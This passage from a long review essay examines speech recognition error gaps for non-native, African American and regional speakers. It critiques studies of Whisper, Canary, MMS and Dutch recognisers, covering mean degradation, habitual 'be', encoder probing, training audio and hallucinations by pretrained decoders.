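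Those percentages mix two things, because the native and non-native averages come partly from different recordings. Two of the non-native collections contain learners taking speaking assessments or practising online, and no native speakers did the same tasks. The Speech Accent Archive gives a cleaner comparison, since everyone reads the same paragraph:

| Whisper model, smallest to largest | WER, native | WER, non-native | Absolute gap | Ratio gap |
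|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 points | 3.3 |
| Base | 2.5% | 9.4% | 6.9 points | 3.8 |
| Small | 1.3% | 5.6% | 4.3 points | 4.3 |
| Medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 points | 4.6 |
| Large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 points | 4.7 |

The ratio rises with model size, as Roll and Graham found, but the absolute gap falls by more than half. A non-native speaker who moves from the tiny model to the large one has about 8 fewer errors to correct in every 100 words, and a native speaker has about 3 fewer. The native speaker's percentage improvement is larger, but it is hard to say that the non-native speaker is worse off. The last few ratios are also unreliable because native error rates are so close to zero.

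NVIDIA's models give another example of a misleadingly low ratio. Canary-1B and a faster variant, Canary-1B-Flash, both had a 4.0% error rate for the archive's non-native speakers. The ratio was 5.0 for Canary-1B and 1.7 for Canary-1B-Flash, only because the faster model did worse on native speakers.

Roll and Graham also report that Microsoft's Phi-4, the newest model they tested, had the largest gap. But on the archive its error rates were 1.1% and 5.0%, a ratio of 4.5, typical for this group. Its poor average is due in large part to one collection of non-native speech, where its error rate was 24.8%, compared with about 10% for the Canary models. Roll and Graham did not report Whisper's results on that collection.

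Their other main finding was that Canary-1B had an error rate of about 10% for speakers of tonal languages, such as Mandarin and Vietnamese, in which pitch distinguishes words, compared with about 5.5% for speakers of languages that use stress as English does. Tone may not be the reason, because these languages differ from English in many other ways and the comparison does not control for how well people spoke English.

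### Sixteen systems on the same recordings

Model size is only a rough stand-in for time, since companies release small and large versions together. Metzger and colleagues looked at time directly by running 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 on the same eight sets of recordings, none of which the developers had used in their published tests. The systems came from Mozilla, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, Carnegie Mellon University, Alibaba, NVIDIA and Google.

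The eight sets come from four collections. L2-Arctic supplies a set of read sentences and a small unscripted set in which people describe a picture story. ALLSSTAR supplies four sets of read speech: passages from *The Little Prince*, passages from the Declaration of Human Rights, and two lists of short sentences from a hearing test. The other two sets come from the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR-83, which covers accents from Britain and Ireland.

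For each dataset, the gap is the error rate for the accent with the highest average across the systems, minus the error rate for a standard accent. The standard was mainstream US English in every dataset except OpenSLR-83, where it was southern British English. Averaged over the period, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English in OpenSLR-83 to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince*.

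To test whether the gaps were shrinking, the study calculated the rank correlation between each system's release date and the size of its gap. A correlation of −1 would mean that every new release had a smaller gap than the last, and 0 would mean no trend. The decline was statistically significant on only two sets, OpenSLR-83 (−0.75) and L2-Arctic's read sentences (−0.60). On L2-Arctic, the system with the lowest error rate for Vietnamese speakers still had a gap of 10 points. On OpenSLR-83, the gap widened again with each of the latest releases, and the newest system, Meta's Omnilingual, had a gap of 9.2 points, equal to the average for the whole period.

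The Irish speakers in OpenSLR-83 are not learners of English, so L2-Arctic is the only set with a statistically clear narrowing for a non-native accent. The other sets do not rule out a narrowing. With 16 systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction to be significant, so this test would often miss a real but uneven decline.

### Setbacks between releases

Metzger and colleagues think the gaps persist partly because accented speakers suffer larger setbacks when a new system is worse than an old one. They measure this with "mean degradation", which they calculate as follows:

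1. Take every pair of systems in which one came out later than the other. Sixteen systems make 120 pairs.
2. For each pair, subtract the earlier system's error rate from the later system's.
3. Throw away the pairs in which the later system was as good or better.
4. Average the increases that remain.

In L2-Arctic's read sentences, the result is 11.4 points for Vietnamese speakers and 3.9 points for mainstream US English. When a later system was worse than an earlier one, it made about 11 more errors per 100 words for the Vietnamese speakers, on average, and about 4 more for the Americans. The worst-served accent had the higher figure in all eight sets:

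| Recordings | Worst-served accent | Mean degradation, that accent | Mean degradation, standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 points | 3.9 points |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 points | 7.5 points |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 points | 11.6 points |
| OpenSLR-83 | Irish | 16.5 points | 8.4 points |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 points | 2.5 points |
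| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 points | 1.2 points |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing test 1 | Nkore (Uganda) | 11.8 points | 2.3 points |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing test 2 | Nkore (Uganda) | 14.1 points | 2.7 points |

The differences are statistically significant in all the sets but OpenSLR-83 and the Speech Accent Archive.

Mean degradation has a weakness that matters here. Suppose four systems come out one after another, with these invented error rates:

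| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | Mean degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent A | 20% | 12% | 32% | 16% | 12 points |
| Accent B | 5% | 3% | 8% | 4% | 3 points |

For accent A, the later system is worse in three pairs, by 12, 20 and 4 points, an average of 12. For accent B, it is worse in the same three pairs by 3, 5 and 1 points, an average of 3. Every release changed both groups' error rates by the same percentage, so accent A's mean degradation is four times as large only because its error rate was four times as high to begin with. Both groups also ended with lower error rates than they started with, which the measure doesn't show because it leaves out every improvement.

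Something similar may explain the L2-Arctic row, where the Vietnamese figure is 2.9 times the American one. Roll and Graham's three Canary models had error rates about three times as high on L2-Arctic as on a comparable set that they class as native speech. Setbacks that raised both groups' error rates by the same percentage would produce roughly the pattern that Metzger and colleagues found. Vietnamese speakers face the extra errors either way, but the figures are weak evidence that developers protect standard speakers in particular.

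Degradation also can't explain the widest average gap of the eight sets, 26 points on *The Little Prince*, because that set has the smallest mean degradation for the worst-served accent.

### Benchmarks as regression tests

Metzger and colleagues argue that standard speech recognition benchmarks serve as regression tests, which programmers usually rerun after changing software to make sure that nothing has broken. A team that wants to add languages or new tasks doesn't need to beat the best score on a familiar English benchmark, but it does check that its own score hasn't fallen too far. Because those benchmarks always include mainstream US English, the team will notice if its new model gets worse for speakers of that dialect, but it may never find out if the model gets worse for Vietnamese speakers.

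A review of the technical reports for the 16 systems found that 12 of 61 evaluations on English speech used a collection that explicitly covers a range of accents. The reports for Microsoft's WavLM and for Meta's MMS and Omnilingual included no such evaluations. The count would be 13 if it included CORAAL, which OpenAI used for Whisper. Even when a collection covers many accents, publishing only an average can hide a problem. Meta tested MMS on the whole of Common Voice, a multilingual collection in which English is a small part and accented English is a small part of the English.

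This is a sensible account of how a gap could go unnoticed, but there is less evidence that it explains the setbacks. MMS and Omnilingual fit well, since neither report included an accent test and both systems did worse than earlier ones on several sets. NVIDIA's Canary fits less well. Three of its nine evaluations covered a range of accents, yet its error rates on two of the ALLSSTAR sets were 6.7 and 10.1 points higher than those of earlier versions of Whisper. It transcribed a Nkore speaker's "the salt shaker is empty" as "the sword sheikah is empty". Perhaps its accent tests covered the wrong accents. To settle the matter, a developer would have to train similar models with and without accent tests to guide its choices, and nobody seems to have tried that.

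### How much of the argument survives

The study's most striking result is a 65-point increase in the error rate for Nkore speakers on the second set of hearing-test sentences. The increase is from Whisper-large-v2, released in December 2022, to MMS, released in May 2023. Different companies built the two systems for different purposes. Meta designed MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, and acknowledged in its own report that Whisper did better on some standard benchmarks. MMS also builds on wav2vec 2.0, the design that maps sound directly to letters, and its output reflects this, as when it transcribed "Please call Stella. Ask her" as "please costella escr". Someone who needed English transcripts in 2023 could have kept using Whisper. The comparison therefore shows that a newer system can perform worse than an older one, but not that the technology as a whole got worse.

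The trend lines have the same problem. Most of the 16 systems are research or open models, and none is an Amazon, Apple or IBM system or a Microsoft cloud service, so the lines provide little evidence about the products that the 2020 audit tested. A line through systems from eight organisations also mixes changes over time with differences between the organisations. Comparing successive versions of one product would isolate the changes over time.

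Following only the worst accent probably overstates the gaps a typical non-native speaker would find. L2-Arctic has four speakers per accent. ALLSSTAR has 102 non-native speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or about five each, but about 35 per group are needed to establish a 10-point gap under Herron and colleagues' formula. With so few speakers, which of the 21 accents ranks worst depends partly on which one happens to include the speakers who are hardest to transcribe. The sentences are also short, so Canary had a 50% error rate on "draw me a sheep" after getting two words wrong ("turn me a say").

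The unscripted set is weaker still. It has 22 recordings of non-native speakers and only one of the standard accent, which is American and was recorded by one of the researchers. Metzger and colleagues report that some of the latest systems have a 20-point gap on unscripted speech, but that gap is measured against this single recording.

Three conclusions still hold. Every set had a sizeable average gap, and some recent systems still had gaps of about 10 points on simple read sentences. Newer systems were sometimes much worse than older ones for particular accents, so anyone replacing a recogniser should test the new one on the people who will use it. Developers rarely published results that would have revealed these declines. The study doesn't establish that gaps have stopped narrowing in general, and it can't show whether more accent testing would have prevented the declines.

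### Dutch recordings, 2021 to 2026

A group at Delft University of Technology has tested Dutch recognisers on the same collection of recordings, Jasmin, since 2021. Jasmin has recordings of Dutch children, teenagers and older adults, plus 53 non-native children and 45 non-native adults, so its groups are much larger than those in L2-Arctic. Each person reads aloud and talks to a machine.

Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, trained a recogniser on 483 hours of speech from the Netherlands. On read speech from the Jasmin corpus, its error rate was 26.1% for native speakers and 55.9% for non-native speakers. Feng, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition*, trained two newer designs on the same training corpus. One was a hybrid like the 2021 system, with separate acoustic and language models, and the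 other was a single network trained end to end.

| System | Gap, read speech | Gap, talking to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, 2021 | 29.8 points | 21.6 points |
| Hybrid, 2023 | 23.1 points | 13.9 points |
| End-to-end, 2023 | 24.5 points | 16.7 points |

The gap shrank by several points without any new source of training data, although changes in how the team prepared the recordings may account for some of that. The 2023 study also supports part of the regression-test argument. When the team compared the old and new hybrid designs, the old one did better on a standard set of news broadcasts but made more errors on the children, older people and non-native speakers in Jasmin. If the team had chosen by the standard test, it would have kept the old design.

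Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested nine company systems and three of their own on Jasmin. All 12 had higher error rates for non-native speakers of Dutch, and the largest gap was 41.4 points. This is not directly comparable with the 29.8 points of 2021, because the 2026 study compares non-native adults with native teenagers, the easiest native group to recognise. Pairing the 2021 results in the same way gives 18.4% against 56.9%, a gap of 38.5 points. The 41.4 is also the worst result from 12 systems, while the 2021 figure comes from one.

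Error rates on Jasmin, like those on the Princeville interviews, depended on how the audio was divided. Zhang and colleagues cut Jasmin into single utterances, then joined them back into long recordings. This lowered Whisper-large-v2's error rate by 12.2 points on average, probably because its decoder had more context. Whisper-large-v3's error rate fell by 4.1 points, but only with some settings. With others, it added so many words not in the audio that its error rate on Dutch went above 100%.

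This may also have affected the English results. Metzger and colleagues, whose clips mostly lasted between 1.5 and 8 seconds, found that the first version of Whisper did badly on mainstream US English in the Speech Accent Archive. But Roll and Graham measured an error rate of 0.9% for Whisper-large in the same archive. Cutting the archive's paragraph into short clips could explain much of that difference.

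Unlike the 16-system study, the Delft study compares two versions of the same commercial product. Zhang and colleagues ran Microsoft's cloud services on Jasmin in June 2024 and again in July 2025. Microsoft's recogniser for Belgian Dutch hardly changed, but its recogniser for Netherlands Dutch got worse in 19 of 20 comparisons. These covered five groups of speakers and four kinds of recording, and the exception was non-native adults in Belgium talking to a machine.

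The gap in error rates between non-native adults and native teenagers narrowed in three of the four kinds of recording. In two of those three, both groups had higher error rates than the year before, and the gap narrowed because the native teenagers' rate rose more.

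## Which features of speech the recognisers mishear

In one recording from the Speech Accent Archive, a Vietnamese speaker reads "thick slabs", and Otter, a commercial transcription service, writes "techs lab". *Language-specific Effects on Automatic Speech Recognition Errors for World Englishes* (Choe, Chen and colleagues, 2022) links the vowel error to the speaker's first language. English distinguishes the vowels of "sick" and "seek" but Vietnamese does not, so the speaker's vowel probably fell outside the range that Otter accepts for "thick". Otter transcribed it with the vowel of "tech" instead. It also changed "th" to "t", attached the first "s" of "slabs" to the previous word and dropped the last one. Five of the eight sounds were correct, but both words were wrong, giving a word error rate of 100%.

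Other errors arise at a later stage, in the recogniser's language model. In AAE, "I be in my office by 7:30" means that the speaker is usually there by then. Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that a recogniser could turn this into "I'll be in my office by 7:30". The "be" sounds the same in both sentences, but the language model gives "I'll be" a higher probability if its training data rarely contained "I be". Only one word in eight is wrong, a WER of 12.5%, but the transcript describes a plan for one day instead of a habit.

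### Non-native speech

Choe and colleagues ran 1,227 recordings from the Speech Accent Archive through Otter. Otter made more errors with consonant clusters, such as "asked" for "ask", when the speaker's first language, such as Japanese, has none, and the difference was statistically clear. The evidence on vowels is weaker because the researchers matched each language's errors to its vowel system without a statistical test. For instance, they attribute Otter's errors with Canadian speakers to "Canadian raising", but that affects the gliding vowels in words like "price" and "mouth", which they had left out of the analysis.

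Accent also explains fewer of the errors when learners talk freely. *LearnerVoice* (2024) sorted 4,139 errors that a small version of Whisper made on learners' spontaneous English. Of these, 37.6% involved filler words and 17.1% involved self-repairs, where a speaker stops and rephrases. Native speakers hesitate too, and whether a missing "um" counts as an error depends on the transcription rules.

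A multilingual system can misidentify the language being spoken before it transcribes any words. *Mitigating Accent-Language Confusion in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Language Identification* (2026) tested one of Meta's language-identification models on three collections of non-native English. The model labelled 93% of the clips in ALLSSTAR as English, 57% in L2-Arctic and only 14% in Svarah, a collection of Indian-accented speech. It often misidentified Spanish-accented English as Catalan.

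### Habitual "be"

Martin and Tang used habitual "be" to test for a grammatical problem, since the word sounds like any other "be". They found 3,350 uses of "be" by Black speakers in CORAAL and tagged 376 by hand as habitual. The rest were ordinary uses such as "they might be in the house". They ran each use through Google's service and DeepSpeech, an open recogniser from Mozilla, first in a clip of the single utterance and then in one of the speaker's whole turn. An output counted as correct only if it contained a "be" with the same grammatical role.

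| Correctly recognised | Google, utterance | Google, whole turn | DeepSpeech, utterance | DeepSpeech, whole turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary "be" | 71.6% | 76.9% | 39.2% | 49.3% |
| Habitual "be" | 32.7% | 28.5% | 8.0% | 14.9% |

The gap remained after Martin and Tang controlled for background noise, speech rate, the amount of context, errors in the surrounding words and differences between speakers. Longer clips helped Google's recogniser with ordinary "be" but slightly hurt it with habitual "be". This would be expected if the surrounding words pulled the output towards mainstream grammar, but longer clips helped DeepSpeech with both.

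The recognisers also misheard more of the words near a habitual "be". In single utterances, Google's got 55% of the words before a habitual "be" wrong, compared with 37% before an ordinary "be". Pronunciation may explain some of this gap, because people probably use more AAE sounds in the same stretches of speech where they use AAE grammar. The statistical controls would account for only part of that.

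Habitual "be" occurred fewer than four times an hour in CORAAL's roughly 105 hours of audio, so even these error rates are consistent with the 2020 audit's conclusion that grammar did not cause most of the racial gap.

### Dropped consonants and "-in"

Pronunciation features are far more common, so they are more likely to explain the average. Mojarad and Tang's 2025 study measured how much two of them hurt recognition: reduced consonant clusters, as in "tes" for "test", and "-in" for "-ing". They used 34 hours of interviews with 68 people in Washington, DC, recorded in 1968 and 1969. An automatic aligner, which matches a transcript to the audio sound by sound, classified each word's pronunciation as full or reduced. Wav2Vec2 then transcribed the speech.

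Reduced pronunciations raised WER by 2 to 4 points. The effect was statistically significant but small compared with racial gaps, which have often exceeded 10 points, and white speakers also say "-in" for "-ing" and drop consonants. These two features can therefore explain only a small part of the gap. Nobody checked the aligner's labels by hand, so its errors may have obscured the effect somewhat.

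The study compares full and reduced pronunciations while allowing for differences between speakers, so it doesn't measure the effect of anything that runs through all of a person's speech, such as vowel quality, rhythm or a poor microphone. Those constant features could explain a good deal of the remaining error. In the same recordings, teenagers' error rates were more than 10 points above those of people in their twenties, a far bigger difference than either consonant feature made. Mojarad and Tang suggest limited training data, acoustic mismatch and other dialect features as further causes of error.

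They also compared Wav2Vec2 with and without a language model. They expected the language model to prevent confusions between near neighbours, words that differ by one sound, such as "guess" for "tes". It did:

| | Without a language model | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on words that can take a reduced form | 12,734 | 8,283 |
| Errors that produced a near neighbour | 1,006 (7.9%) | 277 (3.3%) |

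But even without the language model, fewer than one in ten errors were confusions with a near neighbour, so this mechanism explains little. Mojarad and Tang also trained the language model on all of CORAAL's Washington transcripts, including those of the interviews they were testing, so it had already processed the sentences it was helping to recognise. An ordinary language model, trained mostly on mainstream text, would probably help less. Even this model did not remove the penalty for reduced pronunciations, which was 2.1 points without it and 3.0 with it.

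### Vowels and rhythm

Vowels are harder to study because they vary by degree. Scott and colleagues, in their audit of four commercial services in the Pacific Northwest, tried to tie errors to particular sounds with a "phonetic error rate". It works in three steps:

1. Linguists write down the sounds that the speaker produced.
2. A pronouncing dictionary, adapted to the region, converts the recogniser's words back into sounds.
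3. A program aligns the two strings and counts substituted, dropped and added sounds, as WER does for words.

If someone says "caught" and the recogniser writes "cot", WER counts the whole word as wrong, while the phonetic measure counts one wrong vowel out of three sounds. Many people in the American West pronounce the two words the same way. Scott and colleagues argue that recognisers trained on such speech mishear people who pronounce the vowels differently, and that this and a few similar vowel patterns drive the errors for African American speakers.

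Their data do not support so strong a conclusion. The phonetic error rates were 42% to 54% lower than the word error rates, which they take as evidence that the fault lies in the acoustic model. But giving partial credit for near misses lowers the error rate for any recogniser on any speech. The worked examples are also confusing. Under the stated method, transcribing a spoken "tes" as "tess" should count as no phonetic error, since the sounds match, yet the example counts a missing "t".

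Very few of the errors were relevant, also. Apple's service made 1,854 errors on the African American speakers' recordings, and only 13 of them coincided with any of the three features for which Scott and colleagues give counts. The share was below 1% for every service. The earlier audit by Wassink and colleagues attributed about 20% of errors to dialect sounds, which still leaves most errors unexplained.

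In *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English*, Serditova and Tang (2026) classified more than 3,000 errors that Rev AI, a commercial recogniser, made with speakers from Newcastle, in north-east England. Most involved pronunciation, including vowel quality and the catch in the throat that replaces "t" in words like "butter". They coded only errors they could attribute to dialect, so the study shows that more of these errors involved pronunciation than grammar or vocabulary, but not how much of the total error rate dialect causes.

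Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025), in *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, attribute 50.2% of the vowel errors in southern Appalachia to the Southern Vowel Shift, a regional pattern in which several vowels have changed, so that "bait" can sound closer to "bite". But their recogniser was DARLA, a research tool built on technology that predates neural networks. When Coto-Solano, Stanford and Reddy (2021), in *Advances in Completely Automated Vowel Analysis for Sociophonetics*, tested DARLA's recogniser on 352 North Americans, it got 46% of characters wrong, compared with 35% for DeepSpeech. The 50.2% figure is evidence that shifted vowels can cause errors, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often they do so in current systems.

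Rhythm looks less promising as an explanation. Lai and Holliday (2023), in *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, had 20 Black high school students and 19 white adults read the same paragraph, and transcribed the recordings with Deepgram, a commercial service. WER was about 8 points higher for the Black speakers. Greater variation in vowel length went with higher WER among the Black speakers but lower WER among the white speakers.

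On average, however, the Black speakers' vowels varied less in length than the white speakers'. If more variation means more errors for AAE speakers, their lower average should have led to fewer errors, so this measure cannot explain the gap between the groups. The two groups also differed in age and recording method, since the students were recorded in their schools and the adults joined online. An earlier Appalachian study, *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022), found that neither of its two rhythm measures predicted errors.

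### Inside the encoder

Error counts can't show whether a recogniser lost the information about a sound or kept it and still produced the wrong word. Researchers try to find out by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the speech from the model's internal numbers. If the probe can predict that property for new speakers, the numbers contain information about it.

Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction*, probed the 12 layers of two small encoders. They used 6,760 words ending in clusters such as "st", "nt" and "nd", spoken by CORAAL speakers in Washington and Detroit. The speakers had dropped the last consonant in about half of the words. One probe distinguished full from reduced pronunciations with about 70% to 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

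Another probe tested whether the encoders kept a trace of the missing consonant. Mojarad and Tang trained it only on the "n" from reduced words, where the speaker had dropped a "t" or a "d", and then tested it on sorting full pronunciations into "nt" and "nd". At the best layers, it was right 93% to 96% of the time. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 46% to 53%, so the set-up alone does not explain the result. Mojarad and Tang conclude that the encoders represent the reduced form as a variant of the full one and preserve cues to the missing consonant.

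The training and test data had different speakers but could share the same words. An encoder's numbers for one sound also reflect the sounds around it, so the probe may instead have learned to tell words like "want" from words like "hand", even if the numbers held no trace of the missing consonant. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, but also testing on words absent from the training data would.

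On either reading, the encoder held enough information to tell the two kinds of word apart, which makes it less likely that the sound is lost at that stage. But a probe cannot show that the rest of the recogniser uses this information. Mojarad and Tang did not test Whisper's decoder, and their version of wav2vec 2.0 had not been trained to produce text. They also had no mainstream speakers for comparison, so the encoders might still represent AAE less well than mainstream speech. A useful next step would be to check whether the probe fails on the same words the full recogniser gets wrong.

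### Training audio

*Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) bears more directly on the idea that recognisers have had too little AAE audio. Chang, Chou and colleagues tested four self-supervised models, which learn from recordings without transcripts, typically by predicting hidden stretches of sound. They froze each model, trained a small recogniser on top of it with 100 hours of audiobooks, and compared that recogniser with one that had no self-supervised pretraining. The test speech was 922 CORAAL snippets and 922 matched snippets from young white speakers.

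| Model | Main pretraining audio | WER, AAE | WER, mainstream | Absolute gap | Ratio gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | none | 74.8% | 65.3% | 9.5 points | 1.1 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | Audiobooks | 52.8% | 37.2% | 15.6 points | 1.4 |
| HuBERT | Audiobooks | 43.7% | 29.8% | 13.9 points | 1.5 |
| XLS-R | European Parliament, many languages | 52.7% | 39.0% | 13.7 points | 1.4 |
| WavLM | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube, European Parliament | 28.1% | 21.3% | 6.8 points | 1.3 |

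Pretraining reduced errors by 41% on average for AAE and 51% for mainstream speech. The amount of audio evidently matters less than other factors, since XLS-R, which was pretrained on more than 430,000 hours, did no better on AAE than wav2vec 2.0, which was pretrained on 960 hours of audiobooks. WavLM, whose YouTube recordings may have included some AAE, had the smallest absolute gap. That fits the training-data explanation, but the four models also differ in how they learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the audio.

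The recognisers wrote "is" for "it's" 461 times and "dat" for "that" 69 times, spelling the pronunciation instead of the usual word. They also often added an "-s" that the speaker had not used. So these systems could follow the speaker's sounds too literally and still standardise the grammar, even though Chang and colleagues had attached no separate language model.

For grammar, there is some direct evidence about training data. Chang and colleagues cite a count showing that several public speech collections contain little habitual "be", "ain't" or "done" (as in "it done changed name"). DeepSpeech, which was trained partly on three of those collections, recognised only 8% of habitual "be" in single utterances. For pronunciation, they cite an experiment by Dorn (2019), in which recognisers trained only on AAE did 18.6% better than ones trained on both AAE and mainstream speech. If a shortage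 of audio were the whole problem, the extra mainstream speech should have done no harm, so the mix seems to matter as well.

Training data is therefore a well-supported cause, but nobody has measured how much of the gap it explains. Chang and colleagues' mainstream speakers sat in a soundproof booth, and an automatic rating put their audio quality at 3.0 out of 5, against 2.3 for the matched CORAAL snippets. Part of the gap that Chang and colleagues found may come from this difference in recording quality, a problem Li and colleagues warned about. Separating the effects of training data and recording quality would require training otherwise identical recognisers with different shares of AAE audio and testing them on equally good recordings of both groups. Chang and colleagues say they would run controlled pretraining experiments if they had the computing resources.

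## Language models inside speech recognisers

Many recent recognisers use a pretrained large language model as their decoder. Little of its training text uses habitual "be" or leaves out "is", so the decoder might replace what a speaker said with what people usually write.

Older recognisers, which had separate acoustic and language models, show how this could happen. They gave each candidate transcript a score:

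score = log P(sound | words) + λ × log P(words)

The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, the second measures how likely the words are as English, and λ is the weight given to the second. Suppose a speaker says "she eight", and the acoustic model favours "she eight" over "she's eight" by 4 to 1, but the language model favours "she's eight" by 20 to 1. With λ at 1, the combined odds are 5 to 1 for "she's eight", so the output is wrong even though the acoustic model was right. A pretrained decoder processes the encoder's output and the words so far in a single network, so it doesn't calculate separate terms, but its training on text can bias the result in the same direction.

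The same training can also help the decoder recover "test" from "tes". A pretrained decoder could therefore widen a gap or narrow it, depending on whether a group's errors come more from grammar or from pronunciation.

### Nine recognisers on the same sentences

In April 2026, Ginjala and colleagues compared nine openly available recognisers on about 43,000 recordings. Five of the nine have a pretrained language model attached. About 26,500 of the recordings came from Fair-Speech, whose speakers all read the same prompts, so differences in wording cannot explain differences in error rates.

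| Recogniser | Language model | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Absolute gap | Ratio gap | Worst-served group ÷ best-served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | none | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | from transcripts | 18.6% | 10.5% | 8.1 points | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Whisper-medium | from transcripts | 12.4% | 9.8% | 2.6 points | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | from transcripts | 10.2% | 9.4% | 0.8 points | 1.1 | 3.1 |
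| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | pretrained | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 points | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | pretrained | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | pretrained | 11.7% | 4.9% | 6.8 points | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | pretrained | 13.4% | 10.0% | 3.5 points | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | pretrained | 12.1% | 7.6% | 4.5 points | 1.6 | 2.3 |

Black speakers had the highest WER of the seven ethnic groups on all nine systems. Ginjala and colleagues nevertheless conclude that pretrained language models do not widen racial gaps. They base this on the last column, where the five systems with pretrained language models range from 2.3 to 3.7 and the Whisper models from 3.1 to 4.0.

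That column often doesn't compare Black speakers with white speakers. Whisper did best with Asian speakers (3.3% for the largest model) and much worse with white speakers. Comparing Black and white speakers directly gives the opposite result. Averaged over the models in each design, WER was 13.7% for Black speakers and 9.9% for white speakers with Whisper, and 11.3% and 5.6% with a pretrained language model. Error rates were lower for both groups with the pretrained models, but white speakers gained more, so the Black-white gap, which the 2020 audit measured, was wider with those models both in points and as a ratio.

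Whisper-large-v3 is the only system whose 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlap, at 9.6% to 10.8% for Black speakers and 8.2% to 10.6% for white speakers. The gap is small partly because the system does poorly on white speakers, with an error rate more than three times that of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. The intervals are probably too narrow, because Ginjala and colleagues resampled recordings rather than speakers, and Fair-Speech has only 593 speakers. A gap as large as Qwen3's would very likely remain after correcting for this, but some of the smaller ones might not.

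None of this shows that the language model caused the wider gap, because the systems trained on different audio. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the training audio from that of the decoder. The two Granite systems come closest to a controlled comparison, since they share an encoder design and differ mainly in the size of the language model. The larger model lowered WER by 1.3 points for Black speakers and 2.4 points for white speakers.

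The test also doesn't cover the kind of error that prompted the worry, because people reading commands to a voice assistant don't produce habitual "be", so the decoder had no AAE grammar to standardise. To find out whether pretrained decoders standardise "she eight", someone would have to run the same nine systems on conversation, with transcripts that keep the speakers' exact words.

### Added words and Indian accents

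For accents, Ginjala and colleagues used about 16,400 recordings from Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud and can state their accent. Their most surprising result concerns the 511 recordings of Indian-accented English:

| Whisper model | WER | Words substituted | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 17.6% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Medium | 13.2% | 10.0% | 1.5% |
| Large-v3 | 19.0% | 8.3% | 9.6% |

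The largest model misheard the fewest words. Its WER went up because it inserted 495 words that nobody had said into its transcripts of recordings that contained 5,154 words. It added only 1% on American accents, and the five systems with pretrained language models added about 3% or less on the Indian-accented recordings.

Some of these hallucinations read like ordinary sentences. "Perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" became "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". Others repeated a phrase over and over. A sentence about an unpopular officer became "the 1st day of the 1st day of the 1st day of". This kind of decoder predicts each word partly from the words it has just produced, so once it repeats a phrase, it is more likely to repeat it again.

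Loops accounted for 213 of the 495 added words. Since one loop can add dozens of words, a few bad recordings may have caused much of the increase. The confidence interval for Whisper-large-v3's WER on Indian accents (9.5% to 43.5%) includes the results of both smaller models, so it is unclear whether the large model is worse on average for Indian speakers. It evidently fails badly on some recordings, and those failures matter more to the people who made the recordings than the average does.

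Adding silence changed which speakers the model hallucinated for. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a pause lasting 75% of the recording's length, the large model's WER fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England, mostly because the model added words. The hallucinations therefore look more like an instability in the decoder, which several kinds of unusual audio can trigger, than a fixed difficulty with Indian pronunciation.

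### Audio compression

An encoder turns each second of speech into a sequence of lists of numbers. A language model needs time and memory to process each list, so developers often shorten the sequence first. Ginjala and colleagues call this audio compression. Qwen3-ASR shortens the sequence only slightly. Granite shortens it the most, using a Q-former, a small network that summarises the sequence in fewer lists. Canary-Qwen falls between the two.

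Among the three systems with language models of around two billion parameters, those that compressed the audio more had more unequal results across accents. The ratio between the worst-served and best-served accents was 1.8 for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 2.0 for Canary-Qwen and 3.3 for Granite-2B. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that compression discards fine details of sound that a recogniser needs for unfamiliar accents. When Granite's language model was four times as large, the ratio rose to 3.7. They conclude that the encoder's design matters more for fairness than the size of the language model.

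Three systems are little evidence for that conclusion, and the first two barely differ. Canary-Qwen's error rates were within 0.6 points of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's for every accent, and slightly lower for Indian accents. Their ratios differ mainly because Canary-Qwen had a slightly lower error rate for Australian accents, which is the denominator. The numerator for both systems comes from just 51 recordings of African accents. The smaller Qwen3-ASR compresses as little as the larger one, yet its ratio was 2.7, worse than Canary-Qwen's, so the size of the language model seemed to matter in that family. On ethnicity, the heavily compressed Granite systems had the smallest ratios of the five.

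Damaged audio gives the idea better support. Ginjala and colleagues ran all nine systems under 12 kinds and levels of damage on both collections, 216 runs in total. When they blanked out 30% of each Fair-Speech recording, the number of added words rose with compression, and so did the share that came from loops:

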